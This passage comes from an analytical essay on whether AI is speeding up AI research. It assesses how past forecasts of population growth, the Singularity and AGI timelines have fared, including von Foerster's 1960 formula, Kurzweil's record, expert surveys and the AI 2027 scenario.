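Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the missing part by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave researchers almost no benefit at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, an average gain of about 9 per cent per point. This is well below the threshold. At that rate, each extra point gained from outside the loop would eventually become about 2.3 points, but the loop couldn't sustain itself.

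The fourfold gain comes from Anthropic's staff survey, and the paper describes it as very likely too high. A twofold gain would average only about 4 per cent per point. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If researchers' productivity doubled over the last four points alone, the gain would be about 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. The paper acknowledges that the effect is probably rising.

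The threshold is also uncertain because the paper lists very different estimates of software progress. Putting some of them into the same formula gives:

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 10 times | 5 times | 11% |

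A gain of 9 per cent would be enough in the third row but not in the last, because there the same software progress took more effort. Research effort may well be growing faster than threefold now. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The paper's conclusion that the loop is still too weak therefore depends heavily on figures that only the laboratories have.

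In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls this calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Two of the paper's co-authors wrote the note, and they say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also end because AI helps with only some parts of the research. Suppose two steps in training a model each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before, so efficiency would only double. The paper predicts that AI will help most where results are easy to check. AI could therefore get much better at AI research tests without becoming equally good at other work.

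The trend in AI capability is the most direct evidence of whether progress has already sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Benjamin Todd wrote that Claude Mythos Preview might be the start of one, but warned that it was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. Later models have not made the case much stronger. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 since September 2024 and the roughly 28 that a doubling of the pace would have meant.

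Ramez Naam takes the sceptical side in his September 2026 essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, reading the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's records show agents succeeding more often at the work its researchers give them. Both can be right, because agents' success rate can rise as researchers learn which tasks to delegate and step in when an agent goes wrong. Naam's reading is a good reason not to treat heavier use of agents as proof of faster research.

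The trend could be steady even if AI contributes a lot. If new improvements are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI, and the pauses of 2026 may also have held it back. To separate these effects, outsiders would need to know how much each laboratory spends on researchers, experiments and running AI for research, and how much its software improves each year. Cunningham and colleagues have asked the laboratories to publish those figures.

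## What forecasters have predicted about these routes and how they have fared

Only the laboratories have the figures that would show whether AI research is speeding up now. Earlier forecasters worked from public trends, and some of their predictions can already be checked. A formula from 1960 had the human population becoming infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Most of the other predicted dates are still in the future, and several forecasters described the event so vaguely that observers could disagree about whether it had happened.

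### The population formula of 1960

In *Doomsday* (1960), Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his co-authors Mora and Amiot argued that communication changes how human populations grow. In most species, members compete for food and space, so growth slows as numbers rise. They argued that people, because they can talk, form coalitions, and that in the extreme case the whole population acts as one player in a game against nature. A larger population would then be a stronger player and grow faster. Their theory is an early relative of the network view, except that they measured the benefit of connection by how fast the population grew.

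They fitted the theory to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

τ is the number of years left until late 2026. The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula describes almost exactly the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth. The curve differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent on average. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster's paper gives a margin of five and a half years either way.

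The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates for the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 |

The forecast is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. If the date were five and a half years later and the other constants stayed the same, the predicted population today would still be about 31 billion.

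For three decades, though, the formula looked good. The management scholar Stuart Umpleby's list of papers includes "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the curve at the halfway point. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) dates the start of the shortfall to about 1993, close to that halfway point.

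The change was visible much earlier in the growth rate. The formula implies growth of about 1.6 per cent in 1964, when the actual rate peaked at 2.2 per cent. The formula's rate kept rising while the actual rate fell, and the two crossed around the mid-1970s. By 2023 the formula implied growth of 29 per cent a year, and the actual rate was 0.9 per cent. The actual total stayed above the formula's for so long only because it was already ahead when the rates crossed. Similarly, an AI capability score might stay on a forecaster's curve for some time after the process behind it had weakened.

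The formula failed because people began to have smaller families. Von Foerster and colleagues had assumed that whatever improved living conditions would also make the population grow faster. That was roughly true for most of history, but in the twentieth century people who were richer, healthier and better connected chose to have fewer children. This broke the link between technology and population growth, but it doesn't refute the network view, which depends on the link between connection and invention. It does show that a feedback loop can run for two thousand years and then stop without any sign in the earlier data.

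The complexity researcher Luis Rocha thinks critics have misread the paper. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), he calls it tongue-in-cheek and argues that von Foerster expected social or biological limits to take effect. The text partly supports him, since it makes the date conditional on past growth continuing and calls for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate to about half. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK. But the paper also claims that its readers could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and newspapers around the world took up the story, as the historian Alan MacEachern describes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026). Nobody can score a forecast that counts as right if the event happens and as a successful warning if it doesn't. Some forecasts of AI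 takeoff have the same problem, because their writers hope to change what happens.

### Vinge's window and Heylighen's 2040

In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and in 2010 he told an AI conference that he was keeping to that schedule. It did not arrive before 2005, though few people in 1993 would have expected it to. With four years left until the end of 2030, nobody has demonstrated a system that surpasses people "in every intellectual and creative dimension", the standard he used in 2010, but AI has improved so quickly that it would be rash to call the forecast wrong already.

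By 2010 his list of routes also included "Digital Gaia", a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors. He expected all the routes to develop at the same time and affect one another. That is sensible, but it means that a superintelligence in 2029 would confirm his date without showing which route had led to it. He did name two technologies to watch over the following few years, self-driving cars and machine translation. Both have since improved enormously, mainly through machine learning, which supports the AI route more than the hybrid ones.

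Heylighen's date was about 2040, give or take a decade or two, which gives a window from 2020 to 2060. That window has opened, and his forecast cannot fail for another 34 years. One of the four estimates behind it, von Foerster's 2026, has now failed. Using the middle of Vinge's range, the four estimates average 2035, or 2038 without von Foerster's. This three-year shift makes little difference to the forecast, but only because the window is so wide. Johansen and Sornette's estimate of 2052 also drew partly on population data, so the same failure weakens it.

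Heylighen expected the World Wide Web to become a global brain in the near term, but he gave no test for whether it had. Search engines, recommendation systems and chatbots trained on web pages all use some people's writing to help others. A supporter could call this the change he predicted, while a critic could point out that people on the web still don't act together as one mind.

### Kurzweil's dates and his record

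Kurzweil has made far more predictions, and more specific ones, than anyone else in this section. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he expected that by 2029 engineers would have perfected direct, high-bandwidth links to the human brain. With about three years left, the fastest speech implants run at less than half the speed of ordinary conversation, in a few people with paralysis. The forecast will almost certainly fail unless something unexpected happens very soon. His 2024 book puts the brain's connection to artificial neocortex in the 2030s, so that prediction can't be scored yet.

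Kurzweil's forecast for machines has held up better. He has long expected AI to reach human level by 2029, a date that many researchers considered absurdly early when he first gave it. Current Metaculus forecasts for general AI fall on both sides of that date. His larger claim was that people would keep up with machines by merging with them, but so far the merger is behind his schedule, while AI is roughly on it.

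The last of Kurzweil's dates is 2045, the year he set for the Singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he wrote that the non-biological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. Researchers will be able to check part of this prediction by measuring computing power, but a billion times more computation would not necessarily mean a billion times more intelligence.

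Kurzweil rates his own record much higher than outside graders do. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and rated 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, or 86 per cent together. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to judge the 2009 predictions, and they found about half of them right, which is respectable for detailed predictions made ten years ahead. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements, the volunteers judged more than half false. Their verdicts are more credible than Kurzweil's own, and they suggest that his accuracy falls as he looks further ahead, which is a reason to doubt his prediction for 2045.

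There is also a problem with the curve behind his date. Kurzweil presented a list of 27 milestones, compiled by the physicist Theodore Modis, that runs from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. He called the acceleration exponential. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, shows that the milestones follow a hyperbola instead:

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

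This formula explains 99.9 per cent of the variation and becomes infinite in 2029, not 2045. A list that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled from entirely different sources gives 2027.

The close fit is less impressive than it looks. The formula implies that the gap between milestones is always about half the time remaining before the singularity, so milestones came every thousand years around AD 29 and every century around 1829. A historian in any period who finds recent events more important than distant ones will produce a similar list, with an apparent singularity soon after the date of writing. Modis and Panov used different books, but both compiled their lists around the year 2000.

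The formula can also be tested by adding up its rates from 2000 to 2026, which gives between four and five new milestones, each comparable to the Industrial Revolution. People could disagree about whether the smartphone, deep learning and gene editing qualify. Korotayev reads the date as a turning point after which change slows down, as population growth did, rather than as the start of an explosion. But population growth slowed for a particular reason, and he would need a similar reason for technological change to slow.

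### What the surveys ask

Surveys should be less vulnerable to one person's enthusiasm. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported the best-known early survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to 549 people in four groups and received 170 replies. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and let respondents choose as many as they liked from 17 options.

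The options included no human-machine routes, such as brain-computer interfaces, networks of people, or researchers working with AI. The closest were whole brain emulation, chosen by 29 per cent, and swarm intelligence, chosen by 13.6 per cent. Emulation copies a brain into software, and swarm intelligence usually means a method for programming many simple agents, so neither includes people as part of the system.

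The answers also show how hard it is to predict a route. Respondents chose cognitive science most often (47.9 per cent), while 39.6 per cent chose neural networks, 37.3 per cent faster hardware and 35.5 per cent large datasets. The last three have produced most of the progress since, yet most respondents left each of them out. Some people may have misread the question, because 17.8 per cent (about 30 people) ticked "no method will ever contribute", while only seven said the chance of such a machine would never reach 50 per cent.

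Müller and Bostrom then asked how soon after the first milestone machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer was a 10 per cent chance within two years and 75 per cent within 30. These answers allow for a long period in which machines match typical people but people still contribute, though they did not ask whether people would. Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence gave 90 per cent for the 30-year period, while the most-cited AI researchers gave 50. The conference participants supplied 72 of the 170 replies, which pulled the overall figure up.

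Later surveys exclude hybrids more firmly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked 2,778 researchers when "unaided machines" would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its expert panel about an AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus asks about a single unified software system that passes a fixed set of tests.

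| Who answered, and when | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2012–13 | Machines as good as a typical person in most professions | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents, 2023 | Unaided machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
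| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One software system that passes the tests | October 2032 |

The dates in the first three rows get later even though AI improved faster than most people expected, most likely because the definitions became more demanding. The institute's date also assumes that AGI arrives this century, and the median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40 per cent. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

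Neither these surveys nor the Metaculus question covers which route will come first, so forecasters can give the same date for machines alone while expecting very different things before then. Suppose one researcher thinks that people working with AI will outperform every existing organisation from 2030, and that machines will do so without human help from 2047. A second researcher expects nothing remarkable before 2047. Both would answer 2047 and appear to agree, although only the first expects 17 years of superhuman hybrids.

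We therefore can't learn from the surveys how many experts believe in any of the hybrid routes, whether those believers expect takeoff earlier than other experts, or whether opinion has changed since chatbots and coding agents became common. A better survey would collect three dates from each respondent: when teams of people and AI will first outperform the best existing organisations across most intellectual work, when AI alone will do so, and when human help will no longer improve the AI's results. The gap between the first and last dates would be the respondent's forecast for the length of the hybrid stage.

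### Forecasts with a hybrid stage

The AI Futures Project comes closest to forecasting how long human researchers will continue to matter. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has people and AI sharing the research at a fictional American company. In early 2026, AI assistants make the company's algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster. A superhuman coder follows in March 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher in August, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. In this scenario, human researchers matter for less than two years after the first substantial speed-up.

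In February 2026 the project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. The project was grading its own work, though the 65 per cent result was unfavourable to it. At that pace, the 23 months from publication to the superhuman coder would become 35, moving the date to about March 2028. This estimate is useful but rough, because the scenario depends on feedback that speeds up progress over time. An early delay could therefore grow, or it could shrink if the feedback is stronger than expected.

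The most important prediction for hybrid routes is the 50 per cent speed-up in early 2026, and nobody can say with confidence whether it came true. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, but that finding is consistent with a 50 per cent speed-up.

The forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. Using the model they released in December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo put his median date for the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a project's whole coding staff, at late 2029, and Eli Lifland put his at early 2032. In April 2026 they moved these dates up to about mid-2028 and mid-2030, partly because the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling faster than they had assumed. A shift of a year and a half within four months shows how much the forecast depends on one trend. Revising a forecast openly is still better than defending an old one, provided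 the old versions stay available for grading.

March 2027 will be the first serious test, but missing that date would not prove the forecasters wrong about everything. They called 2027 the single most likely year, not the year by which the chance would reach 50 per cent, and even the most likely year can have only a modest probability. Grading such a forecast fairly requires the probability given to every year, as well as many forecasts by the same person.

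### Who won the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky made few dated predictions in their debate, but a 2023 retrospective tried to score them on what had happened since 2008. It compared how surprised a follower of each would have been by those events, and Hanson did slightly better overall.

| Question | Who did better | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Would Cyc, a vast database of facts coded by hand, be a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky | Cyc still has customers |
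| Would AI arrive before emulated brains? | Yudkowsky | Both gave very wide ranges of dates |
| Would AI projects be able to share methods and learned knowledge? | Hanson | Developers still train most large models afresh |
| Would progress depend on huge amounts of computing power? | Hanson | Better algorithms also mattered a great deal |

The clearest result concerns computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as intelligent as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps on one from 1996. Instead, deep learning took off when researchers could run large neural networks on graphics chips, and for most of the next decade they made progress by using far more of these chips.

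The outcome of Yudkowsky and Hanson's disagreement about whether improvements would spread matters more for hybrid routes. Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay inside the project that made them, so that one AI could get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected designs to converge and improvements to spread, so that the whole economy, including people, would accelerate together. Designs did converge on neural networks, and an improvement to one type of model often helps with others.

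Several readers disputed this verdict. One argued that developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything, as one would expect if Yudkowsky were right. Another pointed out that averaging two models' internal numbers works only if both began training from the same starting point. Defenders of the verdict replied that researchers had connected separately trained language and vision models, and that small developers often train their models on the output of larger ones. The defenders seem right that useful knowledge can be transferred between systems, but these methods are less direct than merging the memories of two minds.

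People disagreed more over what each man had predicted. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, which fits Hanson's belief that accumulated knowledge matters more than clever design. But one fairly simple design learned to do many different tasks, and some readers thought Hanson's view implied that this should not work. The retrospective did not settle either point. One reader remarked that if people still argue about whether a prediction came true after the event, it may have been too vague to count as a forecast.

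The retrospective can't settle the debate's main question, because the takeoff that either man predicted has not happened. Evidence for Hanson's view of human knowledge also doesn't establish that forecasts of hybrid routes were right, because the people who wrote the training text contributed to the model's abilities, but most of them are not working parts of the system.

### Why hybrid forecasts are hard to score

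A forecast needs an event that everyone can recognise, such as a chess program beating the world champion. No such event marks the point at which a network of people and machines becomes superintelligent. A forecaster who compares the network with an individual can claim success at once, because large organisations already meet that standard. A forecaster who requires a vast lead over existing organisations can postpone the verdict indefinitely, because those organisations adopt the same tools and so raise the standard. Genewein and colleagues avoid this rising standard by comparing AI with experts who have only the technology of 2010, and forecasters of hybrid routes could do the same.

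The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the problem differently, by asking whether most members of its panel will agree that AGI exists. This gives a clear result, but it measures opinion. Experts may not agree until years after AGI arrives, or they may agree too early because a good demonstration impressed them.

Even with a clear threshold, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between people and machines. Suppose a person working alone solves 10 problems out of 100, an AI alone solves 60, and together they solve 80. Without the person the team would solve 20 fewer, and without the AI it would solve 70 fewer. These losses add up to 90, more than the team solved, because the problems that needed both are counted twice. If instead neither could solve anything alone, removing either one would lose all 80, so by this measure each contributed the whole result.

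A forecast that AI will do 90 per cent of research by 2030 might therefore be right by one method and wrong by another. Counting tasks favours the machine, since it does many small ones, though counting decisions may favour the person who chose the problem. Removing the people is the most relevant test of a claim about a hybrid route, because the claim is that the capability would be lost without them. It is also the test that companies are least likely to run, since they would have to pay for the same research twice, with and without people.
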